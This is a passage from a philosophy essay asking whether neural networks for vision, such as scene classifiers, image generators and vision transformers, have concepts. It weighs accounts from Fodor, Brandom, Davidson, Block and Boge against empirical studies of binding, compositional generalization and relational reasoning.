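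Sharing a unit is also not what makes the relation inferential. Suppose two networks give the same scores to every picture. One has a single bed unit connected to both "bedroom" and "youth hostel", and the other has two identical bed units, one for each label. In both networks, a bed counts in favour of both places. If that is enough for an inferential relation, the second network has one too, even though its labels share no unit.

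Räz could reply that a shared unit keeps learning from pictures of both bedrooms and youth hostels. If it learned from bedroom pictures to ignore white sofas, the network would also stop mistaking sofas for beds in pictures of youth hostels.

That makes the shared unit more useful, but it doesn't settle whether the network infers anything. A doorbell button reliably makes a bell ring, but we would not say the button infers that someone is in the hall. On Räz's undemanding view, the bed unit probably qualifies as a concept, since it tracks many beds and its response counts as evidence for several labels. Someone who rejects that view will say that using one state as evidence for another takes more than a positively weighted connection.

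### Fodor's circle

In *Having Concepts*, Jerry Fodor (2004) rejects both the view that having a concept is being able to sort things and the view that it is being able to draw inferences. He thinks that having the concept of a dog is simply being able to think about dogs *as such*. If dogs are Granny's favourite animals, someone who lacks the concept of a dog can still think about them as Granny's favourite animals, but not as dogs.

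His argument against sorting goes as follows:

1. If dogs and only dogs bark, someone can separate dogs from other animals by listening for barks, without having the concept of a dog.
2. We could find out by asking how she would sort a dog that did not bark, or a barking animal that was not a dog.
3. This does not work for every pair of concepts. Every triangle is a closed figure with three straight sides, and every such figure is a triangle, so no possible figure could reveal which of the two concepts she is using.
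4. What makes her sorting show that she has the concept of a triangle is that she sorts the figures *as triangles*.
5. She can do that only if she already has the concept, so the ability to sort cannot explain what having the concept is.

Pictures of camp beds and picnic blankets help with the second step because they can show whether a unit responds to beds or just to bedding, but no picture could help with the third step.

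Researchers can look inside a network, though. Suppose one network recognises triangles by counting corners and another by counting sides. They give the same answer for every figure, but switching off the corner detectors would stop only the first from recognising triangles. Researchers can discover this difference without assuming that either network has the concept of a triangle. Fodor partly supports this reply, since he suggests that sorting by a criterion involves a representation of it with the right kind of causal role.

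The reply gives up the idea that successful sorting alone is enough, because it relies on how the network does the sorting. It also assumes that the detectors are about corners and sides, so it still needs a theory of what gives an internal state its meaning. *Fodor's ingratitude and change of heart?* (Rey, 2004) argues that Fodor's own theory of content is open to the objections he raises against sorting. That theory explains meaning by how a mental symbol covaries with things in the world. Triangles and closed figures with three straight sides always occur together, so a symbol that covaries with one also covaries with the other.

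Fodor has another argument against equating having a concept with being able to sort things. Nobody can sort every dog, since some died long ago and left no trace. If having the concept required that, he says, only God would have it. The requirement has to be that a thinker can recognise good examples in good conditions. But these abilities do not combine as concepts do. Blue things are easiest to recognise in daylight, and birds that fly at night are easiest to recognise in the dark. Someone could be good at recognising both and still be unable to recognise a night-flying bluebird, though she could easily think about one.

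Fodor's account leaves it unclear whether the bed unit gives a network a concept. He does not require the network to know anything about beds or to draw inferences, so its inability to do so doesn't count against it. But it must be able to *think* about beds, and he does not say what would make a network's state a thought. He favours the view that meaning is reference, but admits that he has not shown it to be true.

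Prinz and Clark, in *Putting Concepts to Work*, object that Fodor's theory would allow for a thinker that never does anything. In their view, brains exist to guide action, and the contents of thoughts depend partly on what they lead creatures to do. A network that names rooms does badly by this standard too. It never lies on a bed or walks around one, and its bed unit affects only a list of scores.

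### The parrot that says "red"

Robert Brandom argues that responding reliably to things of a kind is not enough for having a concept of that kind. His example is a parrot that has learned to say "That's red" whenever it sees something red, and that may sort colours as reliably as a person does. Iron also responds reliably to its surroundings, by rusting when they are wet, and nobody thinks it has a concept of wetness.

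Brandom says the parrot does not understand what follows from its words. A person who says something is red is committed to saying that it is coloured and that it is not green all over, and can give the colour as a reason for stopping at a traffic light. For Brandom, having a concept means being able to take part in this practice of giving and asking for reasons.

He develops an idea from Wilfrid Sellars's *Empiricism and the Philosophy of Mind* (1956). Sellars describes John, who sells ties in a shop with newly installed electric lights. John says that a tie is green, but when a friend takes him outside with it, he sees that it is blue. He gradually learns to say that the tie only *looks* green under the lights. Sellars concludes that to have the concept of green, a person must know in what conditions one can tell a colour by looking, which requires many other concepts.

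The bed unit comes a little closer to having a concept than the parrot does. The parrot's words lead to nothing further, while the unit's response raises the "bedroom" score, much as a person might reason that a room with a bed is probably a bedroom. However, the network can't defend that step. It also can't withdraw it on learning that the photograph shows a furniture shop, because the weight would still raise the score in the same way.

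Fodor replies that views like Brandom's wrongly put inference before understanding, since one must already understand the premises and conclusion to draw an inference. He imagines a disease, "conjunctivitis", whose victims accept "p and q" exactly when they accept both p and q. Their behaviour fits the rules for "and", but if it is only a symptom, it does not show that they understand the word. Fodor therefore agrees with Brandom that a reflex is not enough for having a concept, but disagrees about what else is needed.

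Rey thinks that researchers can avoid this circle for words such as "and" by defining the relevant state in terms of its place in a system's computations, without assuming that the system already understands the word. One could try the same approach with beds, defining the state by what produces it and what it leads to, but it is hard to decide which of these connections matter. If all of them do, then two people who disagree about whether beds need legs have different concepts and are not really disagreeing about beds. If only some do, there must be a principled way to choose them, and Fodor thinks that nobody has found one.

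### Knowing that one could be wrong

Donald Davidson instead held that a creature can have beliefs, and the concepts that go into them, only if it understands that a belief can be false. Someone who thinks she has a coin in her pocket is surprised to find the pocket empty. Davidson took such surprise to involve recognizing that her earlier belief was wrong.

Davidson thought that this understanding depends on communication. When two people respond to the same object and to each other, each can notice when the other responds differently. In a passage that Fodor quotes, Davidson says that it takes two people "to provide an objective test of correctness and failure".

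The scene network fails this condition. Its training uses a measure of error, but the trained network has no state that represents having made a mistake. A score of 0.6 for "bedroom" reflects how strongly the picture favours that label, which is different from understanding that the picture could be misleading.

Davidson's condition may be too strict. A dog that chases a cat and then barks up the wrong tree seems to have made a mistake about where the cat is, even if it has no idea that it makes mistakes. Fodor also complains that Davidson makes the existence of thoughts depend on an interpreter. He sees no reason why a thought should need someone to judge whether it is there, since a mountain does not. His objection is persuasive for simple thoughts, but the condition is more plausible as an account of what it takes to reflect on one's concepts and revise them.

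### Categories without grammar

López-Rubio claims that natural visual categories "are independent of the syntactic structure of language". His reason is that the networks he discusses do no grammatical processing. They have no internal memory and do not process sequences or use symbols or sentence structures. He adds that visual processing evolved before language and develops earlier in children.

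This is a good argument about how the categories can arise. Even the scene labels don't bring in grammar, since training would work the same way if the numbers 1 and 2 replaced "bedroom" and "kitchen". But the networks only show that a category *can* develop without grammar. Children usually hear the word "bed" while they are learning about beds, and the experiments don't show whether hearing it affects the category they form.

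This doesn't count against Sellars, Brandom or Davidson, who accept that animals without language can discriminate between things but deny that this is enough for a concept. To challenge them, López-Rubio would need a system that has a concept in the demanding sense without language, and he has said that he is not using the word in that sense. Yet in his conclusion he moves from visual categories to visual concepts, which he says can be "acquired without grammatical processing abilities". That follows only if a concept is just a category of the modest kind.

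He allows, though, that abstract thought may take place in language, and he thinks that people later turn their visual categories into linguistic knowledge. A person could therefore learn to recognise beds without grammar and still need language to think that hotels should replace their beds every ten years.

### Categories that belong to perception

Ned Block argues in *The Border Between Seeing and Thinking* (2023) that perception has its own categories, which are not concepts. He holds that perception is nonconceptual by nature, meaning that its representations are not the ones that make up thoughts. If he is right, a network could closely resemble human vision and still have no concepts.

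Block's main evidence comes from studies of infants' colour perception. Researchers show infants one colour repeatedly until they lose interest, and then show them a new one. From about four months, infants are more sensitive to a difference between two colours from different categories than to a difference between two colours from the same category. He takes this as evidence that infants perceive the categories.

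Other experiments test whether infants use colour to reason about objects. In a 1999 study by Teresa Wilcox, a green ball moved behind a screen and a red ball came out the other side. The screen was sometimes wide enough to hide two balls and sometimes too narrow. The narrow-screen event should surprise an infant who takes the change of colour to mean that there are two balls, and surprised infants tend to look longer. Infants looked longer after a change of shape at four and a half months, but after a change of colour only at eleven and a half months.

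Block concludes that infants perceive colour categories for several months without applying concepts of them. The comparison with shape shows that the infants can follow the events. Block says they have a basic ability to think with concepts of shape, so their difficulty seems specific to colour.

*Perceptual Categorization and Perceptual Concepts* disputes both halves of the argument in *The Border Between Seeing and Thinking*. Its first objection is that the experiments on boredom do not show that infants represent categories. Suppose that the border between green and blue is at 50 on a scale of hue, and an infant has grown bored with a green at 45. She then looks longer at 55 than at 35, although both are 10 steps away. She may have noticed a change of category. But her vision may instead spread out the hues near 50, so that 45 and 55 look more different than 45 and 35 do. In that case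 she would perceive many shades and no categories. The stable colour borders in the object-recognition network raise a similar question.

The second objection is that infants may have colour concepts but not find every change of colour surprising. An adult who sees a traffic light turn from red to green is not surprised either, and does not conclude that the lamp has been replaced. Block says only that infants do not *normally* use colour concepts, which is compatible with their having such concepts and rarely applying them. It would also be risky to draw conclusions about all of perception from infants' colour vision.

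Some philosophers think that perception uses concepts. Eric Mandelbaum points out that people can identify the category of an object in a picture shown for 13 milliseconds before another image replaces it. He argues that categorisation this fast is part of perception, and that perception therefore produces conceptual representations. A network that classifies scenes also works quickly, in a single pass from pixels to label. But speed alone does not show that a category is a concept, in a person or in a network.

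Applying this debate to the bed unit requires asking whether the unit represents a category explicitly. *Perceptual Categorization and Perceptual Concepts* uses a test from Dretske. The sentence "the grass is green" has a separate part, the word "green", that represents the colour and nothing more specific. A photograph of the grass has no such part, because whatever shows that the grass is green also shows its exact shade. The bed unit is more like the word. It is separate from the other units in its layer, and if a bunk bed and a double bed both produce a response of 8, one cannot tell from that number which of them is in the picture.

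Even if Mandelbaum is right about human perception, a scene network's bed unit may not be a concept. Both sides in this debate hold that concepts are representations typically used in reasoning and planning as well as in sorting. People can use the categories that perception produces in these ways. A scene network uses its bed category only to score rooms, so the unit would probably not count as a concept on either view.

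Block bases his case on how perception works in living creatures, and says he is less confident about what it implies for robots. He also warns against inferring too much from recognition. He can recognise a pipe wrench by sight, but does not think he sees it *as* a pipe wrench. Similarly, a network that recognises beds may have a perceptual category for some combination of shapes and textures rather than for beds.

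In *Origins of Objectivity* (2010), Tyler Burge says that perception attributes properties to particular things. He calls the elements that do this perceptual attributives. Seeing a plate as round is like the phrase "that round thing" rather than the complete thought that the plate is round, which one could deny or use as a premise. For Burge, concepts belong to complete thoughts of this kind.

A convolutional unit that responds at one place in the picture fits the form of an attributive fairly well, as if it contributed "that bed". But Burge also requires perceptual constancy, the ability to perceive a thing's stable properties despite changes in how it appears. For example, people see a tilted plate as round even though it casts an oval image on the eye. The bed unit responds to beds from many angles, which is at least similar. To count as perceiving in Burge's sense, the network would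 also have to represent the bed itself, not just respond alike to many different images.

*Between Perception and Thought* objects that Block distinguishes perception from cognition largely by the format of their representations, even though some cognition uses the same format as perception. The paper suggests that the difference depends on whether a representation needs a stimulus to be present. On that approach, a picture-like format would not show that the bed unit belongs to perception.

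### Can tests for infants be used on networks?

Because infants and animals can't explain what they mean, psychologists have devised ways to test their understanding indirectly. *How would we know if a machine "has concepts"?* (2026), the abstract of a talk, proposes using these tests, along with those for people with brain injuries, to evaluate AI. It mainly concerns systems that use language. It also warns that current models succeed and fail in patterns unlike those of any natural intelligence, and suggests that the differences may reveal something essential to what we mean by "concept".

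One familiar test is whether an animal that has learned to pick out pictures of trees can do the same with new pictures. A scene network passes the equivalent test if its bed unit responds to beds in photographs outside its training set. In animals, success helps to show that an internal representation guides their behaviour. Researchers can examine a network's internal states directly, so passing the test adds much less.

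Success at sorting pictures may also be a poorer guide to a network's other abilities than to a child's. A child who can pick out beds in new pictures will probably also know that people sleep in them, and will not mistake a ski resort for a bedroom after an invisible change to the picture. Psychologists can rely on such connections because they have studied many children. But a network can pick out beds in new pictures without having either of the other abilities.

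The experiment with the ball and the screen is even harder to transfer to networks. The networks that López-Rubio discusses take in one picture at a time and keep nothing from the one before. An infant's failure to react to a change of colour is informative because the same infant reacts to a change of shape. A scene network could not compare the two balls in either case, so it would fail because it lacks memory, and we would learn nothing about its categories.

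## Can the categories be recombined, revised and used when the object is absent?

Philosophers who think concepts require language, or a grasp of the idea of error, have to deny that most animals have them. Others require flexibility instead, and say a creature has a concept of a bed only if it can combine that concept with others, revise it, and use it when no bed is present. An animal could do all this without speaking, so these requirements are a fairer test for a network that has never learned a language.

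### Thoughts with movable parts

In *The Varieties of Reference* (1982), Gareth Evans proposed the Generality Constraint, the principle that anyone who can think that a is F and that b is G can also think that a is G and that b is F. For example, someone who can think that the bed is soft and the lamp is bright must be able to think that the bed is bright and the lamp is soft, even if she doesn't believe it. Evans made an exception for combinations that make no sense, such as a number being asleep. Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, describe the same pattern in language, where any speaker who understands "Jerry loves Paul" can also understand "Paul loves Jerry".

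The constraint is plausible because these abilities tend to occur together. A person who can think of ten things and ten properties can think a hundred thoughts, each attributing one property to one thing. If each thought required a separate skill, it would be a coincidence that we don't find people who have 99 of the skills but lack the last. If each thought combines a way of thinking of a thing with a way of thinking of a property, 20 abilities explain all hundred.

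Anything like this is hard to find in the scene network. Suppose it also has units for lamps, for red and for blue, and averages each unit's response over the whole picture before it scores the rooms. A red bed beside a blue lamp activates all four units, and so does a blue bed beside a red lamp. The later layers can't recover which object is red from these four averages. Another unit might respond specifically to red beds, but that would be a separate skill of the kind Evans wanted to avoid.

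Elisabeth Camp (2009) thinks the philosopher's demanding notion of a concept and the psychologist's looser one have systematic recombination in common. Boge retells her example of a dog that treats a second dog sometimes as a hunting partner and sometimes as a threat, but always treats a third dog as a threat. It seems natural to say that the first dog has representations of the other two dogs, of hunting partners and of threats, and combines them differently on different occasions.

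Recombination may still be too weak a requirement, so Camp's account also requires stimulus-independence. Many animals can represent what is at a distant place and find a new route there to get what they want. A scene classifier cannot do anything comparable, because when the picture shows an empty beach, its bed unit stays inactive and nothing inside the network can activate it. A bedroom generator does use its bed units when no bed is present, since its only input is random numbers. But chance determines what it draws, whereas Camp's animals use representations for their own purposes.

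### What the parrot Alex could do

Brandom's imaginary parrot only says "That's red". Alex, a real parrot that Irene Pepperberg studied, could say in what respect two objects were the same or different, such as colour, shape, number or type. He also succeeded with objects he had never seen before and with colours that had not come up in the test.

Albert Newen and Andreas Bartels (2007) concluded that having one concept requires a "minimal semantic net" of several concepts. To have the concept of red, a creature needs a concept of a contrasting colour, such as green, and concepts of two contrasting properties of another kind, such as round and square. It must be able to combine either colour with either shape, but not the two colours or the two shapes with each other. Its representations must not depend on the stimulus, and they must do more than group things that look alike. Newen and Bartels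 credit a creature with such a net if that is the most fruitful way to explain its behaviour.

The object-recognition network with stable borders between colours may have part of this, since a border separates one colour from a contrasting one. But the study tested only hues, not whether the network could combine its colour categories with shapes or use them when nothing coloured was present.

Andy Clark (1993) thought that a system has concepts only if it can rework its old knowledge to fit a new kind of problem, instead of just applying it to new cases. Neither condition guarantees this ability. Recognising a bed in a new photograph only applies old knowledge. A child who thinks of beds as mattresses on legs reworks her knowledge if, after a night in a hammock, she starts to group things by whether people sleep on them.

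### A stand-in for a concept

Boge draws on these accounts for a deliberately modest notion of a concept as a relatively stable, revisable representation that has at least some meaning and explains what a creature can do. He argues that there is reason to doubt that networks have even this. In his view, they develop *functional concept proxies* instead.

A colleague who votes for you at a meeting is your proxy there, but can't do the rest of your job. Boge defines his term in the same way. Let T be a set of tasks, x a structure in a network, and y a concept, in the modest sense, that explains how some creature performs tasks. Then x is a functional concept proxy, relative to T, if

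- in every task t in T, x plays all the causal roles that y plays, and
- in some task t′ outside T, it does not.

The units that an image generator uses to draw beds could play the same role as a person's concept of a bed when the only task is drawing bedrooms, but not when the task is choosing where an unexpected guest will sleep.

The definition is permissive. When a reviewer asked whether an automatic door with an electric eye would have a proxy for *person*, Boge answered that it presumably would, because engineers had built it that way. He thinks deep networks are special because they develop proxies by themselves, which is close to what López-Rubio means by an emergent category. He also allows that a network's proxies may succeed at tasks where no human concept does.

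To show that a proxy plays a causal role, Boge points to the generator that draws fewer trees as researchers switch off more of its tree units. He compares this with Alzheimer's disease, in which patients who can't name a pictured object also tend to fail at sorting it, defining it or matching it to a word. This suggests that a single concept serves all these tasks. The generator has only one task, so the comparison supports the proxy's causal role but doesn't show that one proxy can serve several tasks. Researchers could test that in a network such as DINOv2 by removing whatever tracks beds and checking whether the network gets worse at outlining beds, judging their distance and naming them.

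### Why Boge thinks networks stop short

Boge's main argument concerns plasticity, the way a concept grows as a thinker connects it with others. He borrows an example from Gadi Singer of Intel Labs. Biology students who start a course on epigenetics may know only that the word sounds like "genetics", but their concept becomes richer as they learn how it bears on diabetes or antibiotics. The argument runs:

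1. Concepts help creatures cope with changing surroundings because they can acquire new connections to other meaningful representations.
2. Training a network means minimising one loss function, the measure of error that people fix in advance.
3. Pursuing one fixed objective is arguably not enough to produce such plasticity.
4. So unless people build and train networks very differently, it remains unclear at best whether they have concepts.

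A loss function can add up several terms, such as the error and a penalty on large weights. Boge thinks this makes no difference, because minimising such a sum is nothing like practising arithmetic and then learning the guitar.

Boge's best-known case is the generator that sometimes spoiled its pictures with vertical bars or greyish-violet smudges. A person would never learn that smudges belong in bedrooms. If the network treats smudges just as it treats beds, Boge doubts that either means anything to it. He argues that a semantic net linking beds to smudges would not be a fruitful explanation of the network's behaviour, and that correlations between patterns of pixels explain it equally well.

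The smudges are weaker evidence than Boge suggests. Researchers removed them by switching off 20 units, and the pictures improved, so the network could draw the rest of the room without them. The smudges may be drawing errors rather than something the network has learned about bedrooms. Boge speculates that smudges too faint for people to see might accompany beds in real photographs. If so, the network would have learned a real regularity, but nobody has shown that these smudges came about that way.

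Boge also makes a separate argument based on consciousness. Concepts require mental representations, and some philosophers, including John Searle, hold that even unconscious representations ultimately depend on consciousness. Boge sees little evidence that present AI systems are conscious. He adds that conscious experience sometimes helps people reason with a concept. For example, someone can imagine a triangle, vary the lengths of its sides, and see that its angles always add up to the same amount.

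Boge admits that one can reject the link, because many researchers accept tacit representations that guide behaviour without becoming conscious. The triangle example is also weaker support than his argument needs. Some people who report that they can't form mental images can still learn geometry. And if what matters is varying the sides and noticing what stays constant, a system might do that without experience. Boge puts more weight on plasticity, which is also easier to test.

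### Can one goal produce flexibility?

The third step is the doubtful one. In debates about language models, Millière and Buckner warn against a "redescription fallacy", which is to infer that a system only predicts words from the fact that training rewarded it for predicting words. This confuses the goal that shaped the system with a full description of what it can do. Boge's argument is more careful, since he says only that one goal is probably not enough. But evolution also selected for a single thing, reproductive success, and produced animals that learn.

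DINOv2 is a partial answer to him, since a single training procedure gave it features that help with outlining objects, judging distance and naming things. But Fel and colleagues had to train a classifier for each task, because the network could not put its categories to new uses itself.

Gupta, Rane and colleagues (2025), in *Convolutional Neural Networks Can (Meta-)Learn the Same-Different Relation*, came closer to a direct test. Their networks had to decide whether two shapes in a picture were the same. There were ten versions of the task, each with a different type of shape, such as arrows or irregular polygons. Ordinary training looks for one set of weights φ that does well on all tasks:

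minimise Σ L_t(φ)

where L_t is the loss on task t. The researchers compared this with meta-learning, which looks for starting weights θ that do well *after* a little training on each task:

minimise Σ L_t(φ_t), with φ_t = θ − α∇L_t(θ)

Here α is the step size and ∇L_t(θ) is how fast the loss changes with each weight.

A model with one weight shows how meta-learning differs from ordinary training. Suppose the losses on two tasks are ½w² and 4.5(w − 1)², so the first task needs a weight of 0 and the second a weight of 1. Ordinary training on both tasks settles on 0.9, because errors in the second task raise the loss more. But with a step size of 0.1, one training step covers 90% of the distance to the best weight for the second task and only 10% for the first. Meta-learning therefore finds a starting weight of 0.1, which is easy to change in the right direction: one step takes it to 0.91 for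 the second task or 0.09 for the first.

With ordinary training, networks of two, four and six convolutional layers mostly did no better than guessing. With meta-learning on the same pictures, the six-layer network was almost perfect. The researchers then left out one type of shape at a time and tested the network on it. Accuracy was around 95% or higher for seven of the ten types and lower for arrows, lines and scrambled shapes. Lines were the hardest, but accuracy on them was still above the 50% expected from guessing.

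So a single loss function can reward a network for being easy to adapt, which counts against Boge's third step. But the network still falls well short of Clark's requirement. It adjusted to new shapes, but its task was always to judge whether two shapes were the same, and the researchers supplied the examples for each adjustment. The child in the hammock, by contrast, changes how she groups things without anyone setting her a new task.

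### Would people have only proxies?

If failing at one task is enough to make something a proxy, the term also covers some human concepts. A three-year-old knows that people sleep in beds but can't work out whether a bed will fit in a van. Her concept of a bed plays the same roles as her mother's in some tasks but not in others. The same is true of her mother's concept compared with a furniture maker's.

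Boge accepts that some living things may be better described as having proxies rather than concepts. He thinks there is a case for concepts in insects, but that the case for plants is harder to make. He clearly doesn't want to say that children have only proxies. He could say that the comparison should be with *some* stable, revisable concept rather than the richest one available, and that the child has such a concept because she can combine it with others and go on learning about beds.

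That is a sensible reply, but it makes the sets of tasks much less important. The child differs from the network because she can recombine and revise her representation, and failures at particular tasks are only evidence about whether a network can do the same. A network could fail many tasks and still have a concept, though a poor one, or pass many by using a large collection of separate tricks. We therefore need to know how networks handle combinations.

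### A door in the sky

When researchers switched on an image generator's door units in the part of an image showing sky, no door appeared. López-Rubio writes that such a network "often refuses to insert an object out of place". He counts this as knowledge because the network has learned where doors belong as well as what they look like.

Under the Generality Constraint, the same result counts against the network. Someone who can think that the door is in the wall and the cloud is in the sky can also think that the door is in the sky and the cloud is in the wall. Knowing where doors belong doesn't prevent this, because one has to be able to think of a door in the sky to judge that there isn't one there.

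A person can suppose, doubt or wish for something without believing it, but the generator can only draw. One might say that it briefly represents a door in the sky when experimenters switch on its door units there, before the later layers suppress the door. But training gives the network no reason to produce that state itself, because a door in the sky would help the discriminator recognize the picture as generated. The goal that explains why the network has a door category also explains why it doesn't combine that category freely.

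The failure therefore comes from this training goal and may not apply to networks in general. A generator that has to follow written requests might do better, as might a network whose task requires tracking which things have which properties.

### Which parts belong to the same bed?

To think that a particular bed is red, a thinker has to connect the colour with that bed. Psychologists call this binding. Since a vision transformer works on separate patches, it would first have to represent which of them belong to the same object. Li, Salehi and colleagues (2025), in *Does Object Binding Naturally Emerge in Large Pretrained Vision Transformers?*, tested this with a probe, a small classifier that reads a network's responses while the network itself stays fixed. The probe takes the vectors for two patches, x and y, and estimates the probability that they belong to the same object:

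P(same object) = σ(xᵀW₁ᵀW₂y + b)

The probe learns the tables W₁ and W₂ and the constant b, and σ squeezes the result into the range from 0 to 1.

The formula multiplies the two patches' responses because adding them is not enough to tell whether the patches belong to the same object. Suppose a room has two beds, and one number in each patch's vector is +1 for the first bed and −1 for the second. Two patches of the same bed add up to 2 or −2, and patches of different beds add up to 0, so no single cut-off separates same from different. The products are 1 for the same bed and −1 for different beds, so a cut-off at 0 separates them.

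The two patches belong to different objects in 72.6% of pairs, so a probe that always output "different" would be right that often. The table shows how much the probe exceeded this baseline with four large transformers.

| Network | What it learned from | Accuracy | Share of the 27.4% errors removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 | Pictures alone, matching different crops | 90.2% | 64% |
| Supervised | Pictures with object labels | 84.2% | 42% |
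| CLIP | Pictures with captions | 82.9% | 38% |
| MAE | Pictures alone, filling in hidden patches | 76.3% | 14% |

DINOv2 and MAE both learned without labels, so the difference probably has to do with their training goals. Two crops of a photograph often show parts of the same object, and Li and colleagues suggest that matching them encourages a network to represent objects. When they shuffled the binding information at random among the patches of each picture, DINOv2's training loss rose by 9%, and a measure of how well it separated individual objects fell from 35.1% to 28.2%. These results fit López-Rubio's explanation by usefulness, but Li and colleagues caution that they have not established that binding improves performance on other tasks.

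In a test picture with several red cars, the middle layers distinguished one car from another, but later layers increasingly grouped them together as cars. The network thus seems to represent particular things in its middle layers and mostly kinds in its later ones. The Generality Constraint requires it to represent both at once, because a thought combines a thing with a kind or a property.

Singal (2026), in *Emergent Object Binding Has a Finite Spatial Horizon*, found that the signal fades with distance. For two patches of the same object, the probability that the probe recognised this followed the curve

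P(same | d) = a·e^(−d/λ) + c

where d is the distance in patches, λ sets how quickly the signal fades, and c is the level it never falls below. With DINOv3, a newer network, the probability fell from 0.69 for the closest pairs to 0.44 for pairs more than 15 patches apart. At that distance the probe leaned slightly towards the wrong answer.

Accuracy on pairs of patches from the same object fell from 97.5% for the smallest objects to 61.6% for the largest. The probe was 12 to 13 percentage points worse at telling apart two objects of the same class than two objects of different classes. Comparing the similarity of the network's representations of the patches would have produced a gap of only about 5 or 6 points. Singal concludes that binding is mostly local, with a weaker part that depends on the object's class.

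Such a network may not reliably connect a bed's headboard to its foot, because a bed often fills much of a photograph and its ends may be too far apart. Twin beds in a hotel room are harder still, because both belong to the same class. The network has some of the information it would need to think about one bed rather than the other, but that information is incomplete in cases where people have no difficulty. These results come from an independent researcher's preliminary comparison of a few networks, so the exact figures may change.

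### Sameness and other relations

Gupta and colleagues' networks recognised sameness in unfamiliar shapes, as Alex did. But their training labels named the relation, so the networks did not develop the category of sameness on their own. They also answered only "same" or "different", whereas Alex could tell in which respect two things matched. Results for other relations are mixed. *Unraveling the Geometry of Visual Relational Reasoning* (Shang, Kreiman and Sompolinsky, 2025) compared four architectures on puzzles about relations such as constancy of shape or colour. An architecture designed for such puzzles generalised better and behaved more like people than the other three, which included a vision transformer.

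Newer systems that combine vision with language do much better. In *Matching Object or Relation?*, Minegishi, Furuta and colleagues (2026) gave them a test that psychologists use with children and apes. The system sees two pictures labelled with a nonsense word, each showing a row of shapes in the same pattern, such as small, large, small. It then chooses which of two new pictures the word also fits. One repeats the pattern with new shapes, and the other reuses the old shapes in a different pattern. Young children and apes tend to match the shapes, while adults match the pattern.

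GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro matched by relation 100% of the time. GPT-5.4-mini did so 32% of the time, well below the 50% expected from guessing, so it was usually matching the objects. When the researchers asked it to think step by step, it matched by relation 83% of the time. The task was too easy to distinguish between the best systems. On a harder relation, equality of number, GPT-5.4 scored 82.5%.

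The researchers also looked inside open-weight systems. Early layers grouped the pictures by their objects and late layers by the relation between them, and the answer depended on which grouping was stronger. Disabling the parts most involved in the relational answer also hurt performance on separate abstract puzzles more than disabling random parts did. This is evidence that the systems use the same representation in more than one task, which is what Boge found missing.

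### Familiar parts in new combinations

Under the Generality Constraint, a thinker who knows some colours and some shapes should be able to handle every pairing. Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2025), in *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?*, tested this by leaving out combinations during training. Two attributes with three values each give nine combinations. The networks were trained on six, with each value appearing in two of them, and then had to name both attributes in pictures of the other three.

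The networks were nearly perfect on the combinations they had seen and much worse on the rest. With coloured handwritten digits, accuracy at naming the digit fell by around 78%, though for some attributes the loss was only 3% to 17%. In a harder version with only one combination per value, accuracy still fell by 60% to 80% even with up to four times as many pictures. More varied combinations helped, and when training covered at least three quarters of all combinations, accuracy on the missing ones passed 90% in most of the collections. But a person who knew ten things and ten properties could think all hundred combinations without first practising 75 of them.

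The networks that generalised well tended to represent a combination as a sum, with one vector for each attribute:

u(metal, bed) = u(metal) + u(bed)

Suppose a network represents a wooden bed as (3, 1), a wooden chair as (3, 4) and a metal chair as (1, 4). Changing wood to metal subtracts 2 from the first number, so a metal bed should be at (1, 1), even if the network has never seen one. Uselis and colleagues proved that if representations add up perfectly in this way, and the vectors are sufficiently independent, two combinations for each value, such as wood or chair, are enough to recognise all the others.

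Existing networks have part of this structure. The researchers tested DINO networks, CLIP and a network trained on object labels, using two combinations per value. In every collection, at least one network scored over 90% on some attribute, but none was perfect overall. CLIP did best with colours and DINOv2 with shapes. Uselis, Dittadi and Oh later argued in *Compositional Generalization Requires Linear, Orthogonal Representations in Vision Embedding Models* (2026) that, with standard training, networks must represent attributes as sums of vectors at right angles to one another to generalise to all combinations. CLIP, SigLIP (another network that learned from captions) and DINO partly did this, and those that came closer handled new combinations better.

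All this concerns pictures in front of the network, but image generators that follow written requests come closer to thinking of something absent. The generators in *GAN Dissection* could not take a request for a door in the sky, but current systems can. *Easier Painting Than Thinking* (2025) tested how well such systems compose scenes with several objects, properties and relations. The best, Nano Banana Pro, scored 89.7 out of 100 overall, 85.5 when objects had many properties, and 83.4 when the scene had many relations.

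Unusual scenes are harder for text-to-image systems. In *Are Text-to-Image Models Inductivist Turkeys?*, Lei, Pu and colleagues (2026) wrote 1,092 sets of three requests. The first request in each set follows the ordinary laws of nature. The second changes a law and describes the result, for example by stating that ice sinks and asking for a glass with the ice at the bottom. The third changes the law but leaves the system to work out the result. Every system scored lower when a law was changed. The open system SANA 1.5 scored 0.82 on ordinary scenes, 0.35 on altered scenes when the request described the result, and 0.23 when it did not. The scores of the best commercial systems fell considerably less.

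The scoring exaggerates the fall somewhat, because a system gets zero for an altered scene if it scored below 0.5 on the ordinary version. But that rule alone could not lower SANA's score from 0.82 to below 0.64. The systems also did worse when the researchers dropped the altered laws and asked for properties that rarely occur together.

Scores improved when the researchers replaced common nouns with descriptions of the same things. Millière and Buckner point out that a system can fail at a task it is able to do because something else interferes. Here, the common noun may prompt the usual picture even though the system can draw the unusual one. People make similar mistakes out of habit. But a person who draws the ice floating can usually see what went wrong, whereas a generator that only produces a picture has no separate thought to check it against.

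### Do captions spoil the evidence?

Most of the best results on relations and composing scenes come from systems that learned from text. This matters a great deal for López-Rubio's claim, because the text may have contained names for the categories, as it may have for CLIP's Brazil feature.

Learning from captions matters less for the question of whether a system has concepts. People also learn many of their concepts with the help of words, and Alex the parrot had to understand Pepperberg's questions. Captions can also teach the parts without the combination. If a system was trained on captions about beds and about waterfalls, but none about a bed under a waterfall, drawing one on request is still evidence of recombination.

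DINOv2 learns without captions and binds patches into objects better than CLIP does, so captions aren't necessary for that, but they may be for relations. *Relational Visual Similarity* (2025) further trained CLIP and DINO on captions that described the relations in a picture without naming the particular things in it. Both got better at recognising pictures with similar relations, but neither did as well as a system built on a model that already combined vision and language. The paper attributes the gap to knowledge that comes with language. The larger model may also have had other advantages, so this comparison doesn't settle whether language is necessary.

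A cleaner experiment would remove every mention of beds, and of words that imply them, from the captions before training. If the system could still use its bed category in new combinations, for instance by picking out the room where the thing people had slept in was upside down, the category would be both unlabelled and flexible. So far, the categories most plausibly learned without labels have shown limited flexibility, while the most flexible systems have had a lot of help from words.

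### Concepts as an interface

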